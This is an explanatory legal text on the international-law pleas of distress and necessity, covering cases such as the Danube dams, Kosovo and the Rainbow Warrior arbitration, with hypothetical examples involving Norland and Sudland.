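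The Rebecca case differs from the incidents over Yugoslavia in which state had to defend its conduct. A private captain had brought the schooner in, so the United States did not have to excuse her arrival, but Mexico had to defend what its officials had done to her. Distress limited Mexico's power to apply its customs law to a ship that had not come freely. Ago warned that disputes over how a state must treat foreign aircraft and vessels provide only indirect support for the idea that an emergency excuses a state's own breach. The Rebecca case therefore helps show what counts as a genuine emergency, but provides little evidence of how article 24 applies when a state seeks to excuse its own conduct.

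The difference between people and property decided an Irish case. A storm in the Atlantic damaged the cargo ship Toledo in 1990, and its crew abandoned it. The owners wanted to bring the ship into sheltered Irish waters, but the Minister for the Marine refused. In ACT Shipping v. Minister for the Marine (1995), the Irish High Court held that the customary right of refuge was mainly humanitarian. Once nobody's life was at risk, Ireland could weigh the danger to its own coast and turn the ship away.

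The Toledo's owners claimed a right to enter, whereas a state that pleads distress asks to be excused for having entered. The Irish court's reasoning nevertheless leads to the same result as article 24. If Norland tows its sinking coastguard vessel into a Sudland bay against Sudland's wishes, it can plead distress if the crew is still on board and no other shelter is within reach, but not if a helicopter has already lifted the crew off.

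### Lives entrusted to the agent

The International Law Commission required a special relationship between the agent and the people in danger. This requirement rests on the wording of article 24, which protects the agent and "other persons entrusted to the author's care".

Ago's report to the International Law Commission had been less strict. He summarized state practice as covering agents who save themselves or other people, "in particular" people for whom they are responsible, which suggests that strangers might also count. One of the precedents also suggests this. In 1862, Italian soldiers crossed the Austrian border to save a person in danger, and neither Ago nor the 2001 commentary mentions any prior link between the soldiers and that person. By 1999, however, the drafting committee's text covered only people in the agent's care.

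The Commission's commentary states this limit without giving a reason for it. One obvious explanation is the agent's duty of care. The captain of a state ship must look after her passengers, a military doctor his patients and a prison officer the prisoners in his van. When an agent can fulfil this duty only by crossing a border without permission, article 24 lets her put the people in her care first. This explanation fits the word "entrusted", but it does not explain why agents may also save themselves, since nobody entrusted the pilot with her own life. It would also extend the plea to saving strangers, because seafarers have duties towards them too. Article 98 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to make the masters of their ships assist anyone in danger of being lost at sea, if they can do so without serious danger to their own ship and the people on it.

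The limit might instead rest on psychological pressure. A person who is about to die, or must watch someone close to her die, cannot be expected to deliberate calmly about treaties. This account explains why agents may save themselves, and it agrees with Ago's remarks about freedom of decision. But it would lead to a different list of protected people.

Section 35 of the German Criminal Code is one model for that list. It excuses a person who commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty that the person cannot avert in any other way. The danger must threaten the actor, a relative or another person close to the actor. The act remains unlawful, but German law does not blame the person who committed it, because the pressure was too great. Someone who breaks the law to save a stranger must instead rely on section 34, which applies to anyone in danger but requires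 that the interest protected substantially outweigh the one harmed.

The German list in section 35 overlaps only partly with article 24. A Norland pilot who has never spoken to her forty passengers is not close to them in the sense of section 35, but they are plainly in her care. If a Norland border guard on duty sees his adult brother trapped in a burning car just inside Sudland, section 35 would cover the brother. Article 24 would cover him only if kinship can count as a special relationship, and it would be odd to call a grown man "entrusted" to his brother's care.

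The two rules also treat people in dangerous occupations differently. Section 35 normally denies the excuse to people, such as soldiers and firefighters, whose special legal relationship required them to accept the danger. An official position can therefore remove the excuse in German law, whereas under article 24 the agent's position often brings other people within the plea. Article 24 has no exception for agents whose job is to face danger, so a military pilot may save herself just as a civilian official may. Pressure is part of the reason for the plea of distress, but it cannot explain why the Commission extended the plea to people in the agent's care rather than to people close to the agent.

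The need to prevent abuse better explains why distress excludes strangers. Almost any government can find people in danger on the other side of a border. If distress covered all of them, Norland could send troops into a Sudland province during a riot and claim to be saving lives. Necessity would require Norland to show that it had not seriously impaired Sudland's essential interests, but distress has no such condition. A broader plea of distress would therefore let Norland avoid the stricter rule by calling its operation a rescue.

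The special relationship is only a partial safeguard against this. British sailors were in the care of their captains in 1975, and Iceland still accused Britain of using the weather as a pretext. Article 24 also guards against reckless rescues, because the plea fails if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril. A supporter of a wider plea could argue that this condition, with a demand for good evidence, would be enough.

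None of these reasons explains the whole rule, but they fit together if we accept Candioti's point that the agent rather than the state is in distress. A pilot with passengers shares their emergency and has to decide for all of them immediately. Officials in a Norland ministry who send a helicopter over the border are in no danger and have at least a little time to consider Sudland's interests. The requirement of a special relationship distinguishes these cases fairly well. It works badly for a lone Norland border guard who sees a stranger drowning a few metres inside Sudland. He has as little time as the pilot, but on the Commission's reading Norland could not plead distress if he jumped in. Sudland would be unlikely to complain, which may be why the problem has attracted little attention.

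### When strangers come aboard

The requirement of care is also difficult to apply to rescues at sea, because strangers can become a ship's passengers within hours. One example is the dispute over the Sea-Watch 3, a Dutch-flagged ship operated by Sea-Watch, a German organization that rescues migrants in the Mediterranean. On 12 June 2019 the crew took 53 people from a rubber boat off the coast of Libya. Italy refused to let the ship into its waters, although it took some people ashore for medical reasons. After more than two weeks the captain, Carola Rackete, entered the harbour of Lampedusa without permission with about forty rescued people still aboard. Her ship hit an Italian patrol boat, pushing it against the quay, and the police arrested her.

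A judge in Agrigento released Rackete a few days later under Italian criminal law, which excuses a person who acts in performance of a duty. The judge found that her duty to the people she had rescued included bringing them to a safe port. Italy's highest criminal court upheld the release in 2020, reasoning that a ship at sea is not a place of safety, so the rescue was not over until the people could go ashore.

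Neither decision applied article 24. Rackete was a private captain, and no court had to decide whether her entry was an act of a state. But the Italian courts' reasoning helps to explain how a special relationship can begin. Before 12 June, Rackete owed the people in the rubber boat only the general duty to help anyone in danger at sea. Once they were on her deck, they depended on her for water, medicine and a safe course, much as passengers do. The captain of a Norland coastguard vessel should likewise be regarded as having such people in her care, even though they had not boarded at a port.

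This reading gives states some control over who is in their care, so a government that wanted an excuse to enter foreign waters could order a ship to pick people up first. The other conditions of article 24 reduce that risk, because taking people aboard usually ends the danger they were in. If a Norland coastguard crew rescues forty people and then enters a Sudland harbour against orders, Norland must show that those forty lives were still at stake when the ship entered.

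On facts like those at Lampedusa, that would be difficult. The European Court of Human Rights had declined on 25 June to order Italy to let the people ashore, though it said it relied on Italy to continue assisting the vulnerable among them. Exhaustion and despair on a crowded deck are serious, and the captain feared that people would harm themselves, but a tribunal might well find that this fell short of the threat to life that article 24 requires. Norland would have a much stronger plea if its captain had rescued the same people in a rising gale, with her ship taking on water and the Sudland harbour the only one within reach.

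## Necessity: protecting an essential interest

Norland's only possible plea is necessity, because its officials had a choice about sending an aircraft to plug the broken embankment, and the townspeople they wanted to save were not in the pilot's care. Norland would argue that it broke its obligation on purpose because the town's safety mattered more than Sudland's right to keep the aircraft out.

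According to the International Law Commission, necessity concerns grave danger to an essential interest of the state or of the international community as a whole, rather than danger to individuals in the charge of a state official. The lives of strangers therefore count only indirectly. Norland would plead that the safety of a town is an essential interest, not that a particular family was about to drown. The Commission found that states had invoked the plea to protect such interests, including the safety of a civilian population.

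This makes the number of people at risk more important than it is in distress. A pilot with one passenger can plead distress without showing that the passenger's survival matters to the state. If the Norland border guard jumped into Sudland's side of the river to save a drowning stranger, Norland would have to argue that one person's life is an essential interest to plead necessity. A tribunal might agree, since a few metres of trespass would do Sudland almost no harm. But the interests the Commission mentioned are much larger, such as the environment or the existence of the state and its people in a public emergency.

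### The conditions in outline

The Commission did not list essential interests because it thought that whether an interest is essential depends on all the circumstances of a case. An interest can be essential even if the state would survive its loss. The peril to the interest must be grave and imminent, and the state must establish it objectively, so fear that something might happen is not enough.

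Article 25 also requires a weighing of interests. The plea may succeed if Norland's rocks and sandbags push the water onto empty pasture in Sudland. It fails if they push the water into a Sudland town, because Norland has then seriously impaired an interest as essential as its own. The text and the commentary differ slightly on cases between these two. Suppose the water ruins a year's harvest in one Sudland district, a heavy loss but arguably not harm to an essential interest. Under the text alone, this loss does not defeat the plea. The commentary, however, requires the protected interest to outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment, so a tribunal that followed it would have to compare the harvest with what Norland saved.

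Articles 23 and 24 provide that wrongfulness "is precluded if" certain conditions hold. Under article 25, by contrast, a state "may not" invoke necessity "unless" it meets the conditions. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses similar negative wording, and under it a fundamental change of circumstances only rarely ends a treaty. The wording of article 25 means that a tribunal should presume that the plea is unavailable, but it does not add a condition.

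### A plea with a bad reputation

Governments invoked necessity long before article 25 existed. In 1832, Portugal took treaty-protected property from British subjects to feed troops putting down internal disturbances. The British government's own legal adviser said that the treaty was not so "stubborn and unbending" as to deny Portugal the means of survival, but that the necessity had to be imminent and urgent.

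Five years later, British forces entered the United States and destroyed the Caroline, a vessel carrying recruits and supplies to insurgents in Canada. Lawyers usually cite the incident as a precedent for self-defence, but the Commission regarded it as a case of necessity from a time when the law on the use of force was quite different. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded proof of a necessity that left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

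Webster's strict test did not prevent abuse of the plea. In August 1914 Germany occupied Luxembourg and Belgium, and its chancellor told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law. The Commission called this perhaps the classic abuse. Legal writers had begun to oppose the plea in the nineteenth century, in reaction to states that claimed "fundamental rights" to whatever they needed, and their opposition grew in the twentieth.

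More respectable precedents involved protecting nature. In 1893, hunters threatened to exterminate a population of fur seals on the high seas, where no state had jurisdiction and no international rules applied. Russia banned sealing in the area, told Britain that the approaching hunting season made provisional measures absolutely necessary, and offered to negotiate a permanent agreement.

The wreck of the Torrey Canyon in March 1967 is a clearer example. The Liberian oil tanker ran onto submerged rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and large amounts of oil began to drift towards the English coast. After other remedies had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the oil left on board and protect the coast. A state normally has no right to destroy another state's merchant ship on the high seas. Force majeure could not excuse the bombing because it was voluntary,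 and distress could not because the pilots were not saving themselves or anyone in their care.

Britain offered no legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and said that it had tried everything else first. No state protested. The Commission cited the episode in support of necessity, although the lack of protest is ambiguous evidence. Liberia may have accepted that Britain was excused, or it may not have wanted to defend a wreck. States later concluded a convention that allows coastal states to intervene on the high seas against serious oil pollution. A party that acts within that convention commits no breach, so it does not need to plead necessity.

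The standing of necessity was therefore still uncertain in 1990, when the Rainbow Warrior tribunal called the Commission's draft article on it "controversial". The arbitrators in the dispute between Burundi and the Libyan investment company declined to comment on whether the Commission should have codified the doctrine. In 1997, a court ruling in a dispute about dams gave the plea the judicial approval it had lacked.

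### Hungary and the dams on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest, and to share the costs and the electricity equally. According to the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment, a dam at Dunakiliti in Hungary would create a reservoir of 60 square kilometres and send most of the river into a canal on Czechoslovak territory. The canal would feed a 720-megawatt power plant at Gabčíkovo. Hungary expected the plant to run in "peak mode", holding water back and releasing it twice a day when demand for electricity was highest. A second dam, at Nagymaros in Hungary, would even out the resulting surges.

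By the spring of 1989 the Dunakiliti dam was 90 per cent complete, but at Nagymaros the builders had put up little more than dykes and a temporary dam to keep the site dry. Public criticism in Hungary was intense. On 13 May the government suspended work at Nagymaros, only three months after signing a protocol to finish the project 15 months earlier than planned. In July it extended the suspension to Dunakiliti, and in October it abandoned Nagymaros.

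Hungary pleaded "ecological necessity". It feared that groundwater would fall across the Szigetköz, a wetland along the old riverbed, and that the plants and animals there would die out. It also argued that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed downstream and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia, which inherited the treaty when Czechoslovakia split up in 1993, replied that Hungary's predictions were far too pessimistic and that engineers could solve most of the problems.

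Hungary could not have relied on force majeure, because its builders were able to continue, or on distress, because no Hungarian official was saving people in his care. The residents of Budapest needed clean water, but they depended on their government only as any population does, which is not enough for distress.

The Court accepted that necessity is part of customary law, on an exceptional basis. This settled the main controversy, but the Court's reasoning was brief. The two states had agreed to apply the criteria in the Commission's draft, and the Court relied on the Commission's work without reviewing state practice itself. In 2001 the Commission cited the judgment as authority for its article. A sceptic could object that each body relied on the other, although the Commission had gathered older incidents, such as the seal dispute and the Torrey Canyon, before the Court ruled.

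The Court also had "no difficulty" in treating Hungary's concern for its natural environment as an essential interest, but the plea failed on the requirement of a grave and imminent peril. Hungary had repeatedly said in 1989 that it was uncertain about the ecological effects and needed more studies, and the Court held that uncertainty alone cannot establish a peril. A distant danger may be imminent, but only if it is already certain and inevitable. At Nagymaros, most of the feared damage depended on how the power plant would operate, and the two governments had not yet settled the final operating rules. The threat to Budapest's wells was more pressing, but digging for building materials had already deepened the riverbed there to the planned level before 1980, so the dam was not the sole cause of the danger.

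Around Gabčíkovo, the harm would have come mainly from slow natural processes. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after construction ended. This was a good scientific reason for caution, but it weakened Hungary's plea because it showed that nobody had yet established the peril.

The Court also rejected the plea because Hungary had other means of protecting itself, such as purifying river water for Budapest, and had helped to bring about the situation by its own conduct. Because the plea had already failed, the judges did not consider whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the Danube into its own canal, and the International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)*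 (1997), reported that both states had breached their obligations.

The demand for certainty makes necessity hard to invoke for precautionary measures. A government that faces a one-in-five chance of losing its capital's drinking water has good reason to act, but on a strict reading of the judgment it has no plea. The Commission softened this requirement in 2001, when it wrote that some uncertainty about the future does not disqualify a state if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Its own precedents also allow some scope for precaution. The Russian minister who defended the ban on sealing in 1893 stressed that it was essentially precautionary.

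### Belgium's argument about Kosovo

Two years after the Danube judgment, Belgium invoked necessity before the same Court to defend an air campaign. In March 1999, North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) states began bombing the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, whose forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. Yugoslavia sued ten of these states and asked the Court to order an immediate halt to the bombing. Most of the ten argued mainly that the Court lacked jurisdiction, but Belgium also defended the bombing itself. At the hearing on 10 May, it announced an argument on "the necessity for the use of force", and two days later it returned to the subject of armed intervention "for urgent humanitarian reasons" (International Court of Justice, 1999).

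Belgium's counsel, Rusen Ergec, argued first that the intervention was lawful. He said that the United Nations Charter prohibits force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, and that NATO was attacking neither but trying to stop a humanitarian catastrophe. In the alternative, he pleaded necessity, arguing that if the bombing did breach the ban on force, Belgium had acted to protect higher-ranking values, above all the right to life of the people in Kosovo. *Legality of Use of Force (Serbia and Montenegro v. Belgium)*, Gintis's brief for law students, also lists necessity as a further defence alongside the claim of lawful intervention.

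Belgium was right to plead necessity rather than distress for the danger it described, because none of the hundreds of thousands of people at risk were in its pilots' care. It is less clear that necessity can excuse bombing. The International Law Commission wrote in 2001 that article 25 does not cover whether humanitarian intervention by force is lawful without the Security Council's authority. That depends on the primary rules about force, which already take emergencies into account. Article 26 is a second obstacle, because no plea can excuse aggression. A supporter of Belgium would reply that a rescue is not aggression, but that is also an argument about the primary rules. Necessity would not help Belgium either way, because the plea would be unnecessary if that argument succeeded and barred if it failed.

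The Court never reached the issue. On 2 June 1999 it refused to order a halt because it saw no basis for jurisdiction, and in 2004 it dismissed the case for the same reason. Belgium had also invoked necessity in 1960 for its military intervention in the Congo, but the Security Council debated the intervention without discussing the plea as such.

### Which plea fits a pandemic?

Pandemic measures are a useful test of the boundary between distress and necessity because protecting a population from a virus does not require force. Suppose that Norland closes its borders during an epidemic, although a treaty with Sudland guarantees free movement. Norland's health minister might prefer to plead distress. She could argue that the law puts the health of the whole population in her care, and that article 24 does not define "entrusted".

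The preference is understandable, because distress requires that the minister had no other reasonable way to save lives, while necessity requires that the closure was the only way. But if a minister counts as having an entire population in her care, almost any general emergency becomes a case of distress, and the stricter conditions of article 25 lose most of their purpose. Distress better fits the captain of a Norland naval vessel who enters a Sudland port against orders because several of her crew will die without a ventilator.

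A border closure therefore belongs under necessity. Norland could easily show that public health is an essential interest. The peril would be harder to prove in the first weeks, when doctors do not yet know how many patients a new virus kills. The Commission's reference to evidence reasonably available at the time would help Norland here. Norland would have most trouble explaining why tests and quarantine would not have been enough, especially if its neighbours managed with them.

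Weighing the interests can lead to different results for measures that have the same purpose. Closing a border mostly disrupts the neighbour's trade and travel. In March 2020 several governments, including Germany's, restricted exports of masks and other protective equipment. If Norland keeps masks that it has promised to Sudland's hospitals, it may protect its own nurses by putting Sudland's at risk. The plea could then fail even if Norland had no other source of masks.

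Article 25 also excludes necessity where the obligation itself rules it out, even implicitly. The Commission had in mind rules that states made for abnormal situations of peril. The International Health Regulations, a binding instrument of the World Health Organization, may be an example. Their Article 43 lets a state go beyond the organization's recommendations, provided its measures do not restrict international traffic more than reasonably available alternatives would. A state that respects this limit has not broken the rule, while one that exceeds it had a milder alternative and would probably fail the test of necessity as well. The plea matters more for treaties that do not provide for epidemics, such as some agreements on air traffic or foreign investment.

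### Who may speak for the public?

A state can invoke necessity to protect its own population, as when a health minister closes the borders, but also to protect interests beyond its own. Belgium claimed to be protecting people in another state, and Russia's ban on sealing protected animals that belonged to nobody. The Commission broadened the plea when it revised its text. The draft that the Court applied to Hungary covered only an essential interest "of the State". The 2001 version omits that phrase, and the commentary confirms that the interest may be one of the international community as a whole.

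A state does not need to be appointed by the international community to act for it, so any government can decide that the oceans or a foreign minority need its protection. The main safeguard is that the invoking state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions, as the Court held in the Danube case. The earlier draft protected only the essential interests of the state to which the obligation was owed. To balance the wider plea, the 2001 text also requires that the breach not seriously impair an essential interest of the international community.

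A fishing dispute in 1995 shows how hard it can be to tell whose interest a state is protecting. Canada believed that fish stocks on the Grand Banks, which straddle the limit of its waters, were "threatened with extinction". It considered the measures of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization ineffective, so its officials boarded and seized a Spanish ship, the Estai, on the high seas. Canada said that it had to stop overfishing. Spain answered that conservation could not justify the arrest, because Canada was a member of the organization and had violated its rules. Canada also had its own interest in the stocks, because its fishermen depended on them.

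In April 1995 Canada agreed with the European Community to release the ship and to repeal the rules that applied its fisheries law to Spanish and Portuguese vessels in the area. Spain's case against Canada ended in 1998, when the International Court of Justice held that it had no jurisdiction. Under the Commission's 2001 commentary, a state must consider what it could achieve with other states or through an international organization before it acts alone. The commentary gives conservation measures by a regional fisheries agency as an example. If the competent body can still protect the stock, seizing a ship is not the only way to protect it.

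### A narrower plea for international organizations

In its articles on the responsibility of international organizations, the International Law Commission (2011) gave organizations a narrower plea of necessity than states, even though an organization with a mandate from its members might seem better placed than a single government to speak for the public. The Commission copied force majeure and distress almost word for word, replacing "State" with "organization". It saw no reason to treat organizations differently from states when a storm prevents them from meeting an obligation or when a pilot they employ breaches one to save her life.

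Under Article 25 of the 2011 articles, an international organization may plead necessity only to protect an essential interest of its member states or of the international community, and only if international law gives it the function of protecting that interest. It cannot rely on an essential interest of its own unless that interest coincides with one of theirs. The other conditions are the same as for states.

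Suppose Norland and Westland set up a river authority to protect them from floods. To save a town in Westland, the authority opens a sluice that it had promised Sudland to keep shut. It may plead necessity, because protecting its members from floods is its function. If a development bank owned by the same two countries controlled the sluice and opened it to save the town, the plea would fail, because flood protection is not the bank's function. The river authority also could not plead necessity if it opened the sluice to save its own headquarters, unless losing the building would endanger an essential interest of its members, for example by disabling the flood warnings.

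The Commission was stricter because there was hardly any practice to build on and because a broad plea would create a considerable risk that organizations would disregard their obligations. The commentary's main example is a minor one, a 2003 decision about CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which an international labour tribunal held that an organization may have to open an absent employee's email account for reasons of urgency.

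The Commission also referred to the principle of speciality, under which an organization has only the powers that its members give it. A state is responsible for the general welfare of its people and does not need a treaty authorizing it to prevent a flood. If an organization could plead necessity for any worthy cause, it could use emergencies to take on tasks that its members never assigned it.

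Governments had disagreed sharply over whether organizations should have the plea at all. In the debates summarized by the International Law Commission (2006), France, Russia, Austria, Belgium, Cuba and the Nordic states were in favour, while Germany, China, Poland, Belarus and Greece were against. As a compromise, the Commission's 2006 draft allowed an organization to protect only interests of the international community as a whole. Some of the Commission's members objected that this left out the interests of the organization's own member states, which the final text includes. Under the 2006 wording, the river authority would have had to argue that protecting one Westland town was an interest of the international community as a whole.

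Under the two versions of article 25, an organization may need a mandate to plead necessity where a member state would not need one for the same act, which is an odd result. Belgium could at least claim, without anyone's mandate, to be protecting an interest of the international community in Kosovo. If Yugoslavia had been able to sue NATO itself over the same bombing, NATO would have had to show under the 2011 rule that international law gave it the function of protecting the people there. The bar on force would probably have defeated both pleas.

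## The Rainbow Warrior arbitration as a worked case

Most of the precedents for distress involve storms and damaged aircraft. *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)* (1990) concerned two French officers whom France flew home from a Pacific island, one because he had severe abdominal pains and the other because her father was dying. The Arbitral Tribunal had to decide whether such reasons could excuse the breach of a treaty, and considered force majeure, distress and necessity in turn.

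### How the two officers came to Hao

On 10 July 1985, French secret agents sank the Rainbow Warrior, a ship belonging to the environmental group Greenpeace, with two bombs in Auckland Harbour. Fernando Pereira, a Dutch citizen, drowned. New Zealand police arrested two of the agents, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur. In September, France admitted that its agents had acted under orders. Mafart and Prieur pleaded guilty to manslaughter and wilful damage, and in November the chief justice sentenced each of them to ten years in prison.

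France wanted the officers back immediately, while New Zealand refused to free them after only a fraction of their sentences. In June 1986 the two governments asked the UN Secretary-General for a binding ruling. He ruled that France must apologize and pay New Zealand US$7 million. New Zealand would hand over the officers, and France would keep them for three years at its military base on Hao, an isolated island in French Polynesia.

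The governments set out the terms of the ruling in an agreement on 9 July 1986. The officers were to stay on Hao for "not less than three years", and they could not leave "for any reason, except with the mutual consent of the two Governments". France made the payment and took both officers to the island that month.

### Major Mafart leaves the island

Mafart had had abdominal trouble since an operation 22 years earlier. He was in hospital on Hao in July 1987, but France did not mention this in its quarterly reports to New Zealand. On 7 December the base commander told Paris that Mafart needed examinations and care that were not available on the island. The defence minister sent a military doctor, Dr Maurel, who reported on 10 December that Mafart's condition justified an emergency return to a hospital in mainland France. Maurel proposed to put him on the aircraft leaving on Sunday 13 December.

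France asked for New Zealand's consent only after receiving this report. New Zealand was twelve hours ahead of Paris and almost a day ahead of Hao.

| New Zealand time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 12 December, 10 to 11 a.m. | The French ambassador asks New Zealand to consent to Mafart's urgent transfer to France. |
| Saturday, 2 to 3 p.m. | About four hours later, New Zealand replies that it wants one of its own military doctors to examine Mafart on Hao first. It offers to fly the doctor there in a military aircraft. |
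| Sunday 13 December, early morning | Some sixteen hours after that reply, France refuses to let the aircraft land because the base is closed to foreign aircraft. It offers an examination in Paris instead. |
| Sunday, later | New Zealand proposes to send the doctor to Papeete in Tahiti, from where a French aircraft could take him to Hao. France believes that he would then have to go home to report, which would take days. New Zealand later denies this. |
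| Around midnight | France announces that "in this case of force majeure" it is flying Mafart out. The aircraft leaves Hao at about this time. |
| Monday 14 December, 9.30 p.m. (9.30 a.m. in Paris) | Mafart arrives in Paris and goes to the Val-de-Grâce hospital. |

Dr R. S. Croxson, a New Zealander living in London, examined Mafart for New Zealand that afternoon. He concluded that Mafart was not a malingerer and needed detailed investigations that Hao could not provide. But he thought it "highly arguable" whether an emergency evacuation, rather than a planned urgent one, had been necessary. Maurel had hesitated when Croxson asked whether Mafart might need an emergency operation.

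Weeks of tests produced no firm diagnosis. On 28 January 1988 the French doctor in charge, Professor Daly, declared Mafart unfit to serve overseas for an indefinite period. Croxson had examined Mafart again three days earlier with a specialist, Dr Christopher Mallinson, and reported on 12 February that Mafart could return to Hao at once. France kept him in Paris, where he entered the War College in September and became a lieutenant colonel in October.

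### Captain Prieur leaves the island

Five months after Mafart's departure, France and New Zealand were close to an agreement about Prieur when France suddenly gave a different reason for bringing her home.

| Paris time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 May 1988 | France tells New Zealand that Prieur, who is almost 39, is six weeks pregnant with her first child and needs care that Hao cannot provide. |
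| 4 May | New Zealand replies that it would not unreasonably withhold consent if the medical situation justified her departure. Both sides agree that a New Zealand doctor, Bernard Brenner, will examine her on Hao. |
| 5 May | An airline strike delays Brenner until 6 May. |
| 5 May, 11 a.m. | France informs New Zealand's ambassador that Prieur's father is dying of cancer in Paris. It wants either Brenner to leave Auckland within three or four hours or Prieur to leave Hao immediately. This time it is willing to let a New Zealand aircraft land on Hao. |
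| 5 May, 9.30 p.m. | New Zealand answers that it cannot get an aircraft ready in time and does not consent to her leaving because of her father. Its offer concerning the pregnancy still stands. |
| 5 May, 10.30 p.m. | France announces that she is leaving immediately. |
| 5 May, 11.30 p.m. | A special flight takes off from Hao with Prieur on board. |

Prieur's father died on 16 May. In July, Croxson found that Prieur's pregnancy was proceeding normally, and Prieur gave birth in December. France never sent her back to Hao. She had spent a little over 21 months there, and Mafart less than 17.

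### Treaty law for the obligation, responsibility law for the excuse

New Zealand requested arbitration in September 1988. It appointed Sir Kenneth Keith to the tribunal, France appointed Jean-Denis Bredin, and the two governments agreed on Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga as chairman. France admitted that it had not obtained consent for either removal, so the main question was whether it had an excuse.

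New Zealand argued that only the law of treaties could excuse France's failure to keep the officers on Hao. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lists grounds on which a state may stop performing a treaty, such as impossibility and a fundamental change of circumstances. In New Zealand's view, a state that could not meet those conditions should not be able to plead force majeure or distress instead. If the tribunal had agreed, France would have lost almost at once, since the base on Hao still existed and the officers could have stayed there.

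France replied that the law of treaties determines what a state has promised, while the law of responsibility determines what follows if it breaks that promise. The Arbitral Tribunal largely accepted this division. It used treaty law to decide what the 1986 agreement required, how serious the breaches were and when the obligations expired. It used the law of responsibility for excuses and remedies, because the same rules of responsibility apply to every international obligation, whether or not it comes from a treaty.

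This is a sound answer to New Zealand's general argument, but New Zealand also argued more narrowly that the words "for any reason" in this agreement left no room for exceptions. The tribunal accepted that a treaty may limit the general law of responsibility, yet it did not explain why these words had not done so.

Keith's separate opinion explained why distress could justify departing from an obligation that sounds absolute. The rule that a state controls its own airspace sounds absolute too, but nobody thinks that a foreign aircraft in distress violates it. He agreed with an example from France's lawyers, in which a shark attacks one of the officers at Hao and the French authorities fly the victim to Papeete for life-saving surgery before they can consult Wellington. It is hard to believe that the two governments meant to forbid such an evacuation.

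### Which of the three pleas?

In 1990 the International Law Commission's articles were still a draft, which covered force majeure in article 31, distress in article 32 and necessity in article 33. The tribunal started with force majeure because France had used the term in its note of December 1987. At the hearing, one of France's lawyers said that France was not invoking force majeure under the law of responsibility. France's chief representative was less definite, saying that it had referred to the whole theory of circumstances that exclude or "attenuate" illegality.

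The tribunal dealt briefly with force majeure and rejected it because the plea requires material impossibility. France could have left Mafart where he was, even if that might have been bad for his health. France's note also referred to the French authorities' duty "to protect the health of their agents". This was the start of a better argument, close to distress, although France called it force majeure.

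All three arbitrators accepted that France could in principle plead distress. The Commission's 1979 commentary had suggested that the plea might apply by analogy outside the usual cases of ships and aircraft, and the tribunal followed it. The tribunal also relied on the commentary to hold that distress could protect a person's physical integrity as well as life. This was a generous reading, because draft article 32 mentioned only saving life.

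The tribunal set necessity aside because draft article 33 concerned grave danger to the state and its vital interests, and France had not claimed to be in any such danger. That reason was sufficient, but the tribunal also called the doctrine controversial and quoted a manual of international law which denied that any general defence of necessity existed. According to a note in the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary, the tribunal's chairman, Jiménez de Aréchaga, had written the manual's chapter on international responsibility, so the quoted passage was apparently his own. The International Court of Justice nevertheless accepted necessity seven years later.

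### What France had to show

In the United Nations' *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990), an edition of the award with numbered paragraphs, the test for France's plea is in paragraph 79. France had to show three things:

1. There were very exceptional circumstances of extreme urgency, involving medical or other elementary considerations. New Zealand must also have promptly recognized those circumstances afterwards, or there must be clear proof of them.
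2. France restored the situation on Hao as soon as the emergency was over.
3. France made a good-faith effort to obtain New Zealand's consent.

The tribunal applied this test separately to each officer. Two of the three arbitrators found that France met the requirements of urgency and good faith when it removed Mafart. But France did not return him in time, and its plea for Prieur failed completely.

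### Mafart: a lawful departure and an unlawful stay

Jiménez de Aréchaga and Bredin, the majority, thought that neither government was to blame for the failure to examine Mafart on Hao. The request came at a weekend, the two capitals were half a day apart in time zone, and officials working in two languages misunderstood each other. The majority also accepted that obstructing New Zealand was not France's reason for keeping its ban on foreign aircraft. New Zealand had pointed out that an American military aircraft had once landed on Hao, and that France was willing to lift the ban for Prieur. The majority did not address either point in its reasoning.

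On urgency, the majority relied heavily on New Zealand's conduct after the flight. It reasoned that New Zealand would very likely have consented if its doctor had confirmed the emergency. Once New Zealand had agreed to examine Mafart in Paris, it could avoid implied consent only by immediately and formally denying the medical grounds and demanding his return to Hao, or at least to Papeete. The majority found that it had not done this. The majority took Croxson's first report to support some kind of evacuation. Croxson wrote in his February report that there was no evidence that Mafart had faced an impending obstruction when he left Hao, but the majority dismissed this as "post-facto wisdom".

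The implied consent argument is weak, because New Zealand had protested from the start. On 14 December its embassy recorded a "serious objection" to the transfer, and Prime Minister David Lange wrote that Mafart must return immediately if the examination did not confirm an urgent condition. On 23 December New Zealand wrote that there had been no emergency. In the majority's favour, Lange had also offered to let Mafart stay in Paris until he was well enough to return, so New Zealand was not demanding that he leave in the middle of his tests.

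Two arbitrators held that France had not breached its obligations by removing Mafart on 13 December 1987. Keith dissented, according to the case summary in the France-New Zealand Arbitration Tribunal's *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)* (1990).

The arbitrators agreed that France had committed a material and continuing breach from 12 February 1988 by failing to send Mafart back. They found that the emergency had ended by then. Daly had declared him unfit to serve overseas, but under the agreement he only had to be on the island, not serve there, and nobody had suggested that its climate or food would harm him. Daly also wanted him near a modern hospital in case he needed surgery, but he could have had it at any normally equipped surgical centre.

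Keith agreed that Mafart needed tests unavailable on Hao, but he objected to the timing. France had known about the problem since at least 7 December and contacted New Zealand only on the evening of Friday 11 December, Paris time. The New Zealand aircraft would have reached Hao less than 30 hours after the request and about twelve hours before Mafart's flight was due to leave. France could also have delayed its own flight or suggested another way for a New Zealand doctor to examine him. In Keith's view, the 20-hour flight and the week that passed before Mafart reached Paris showed that this was not a case of extreme distress.

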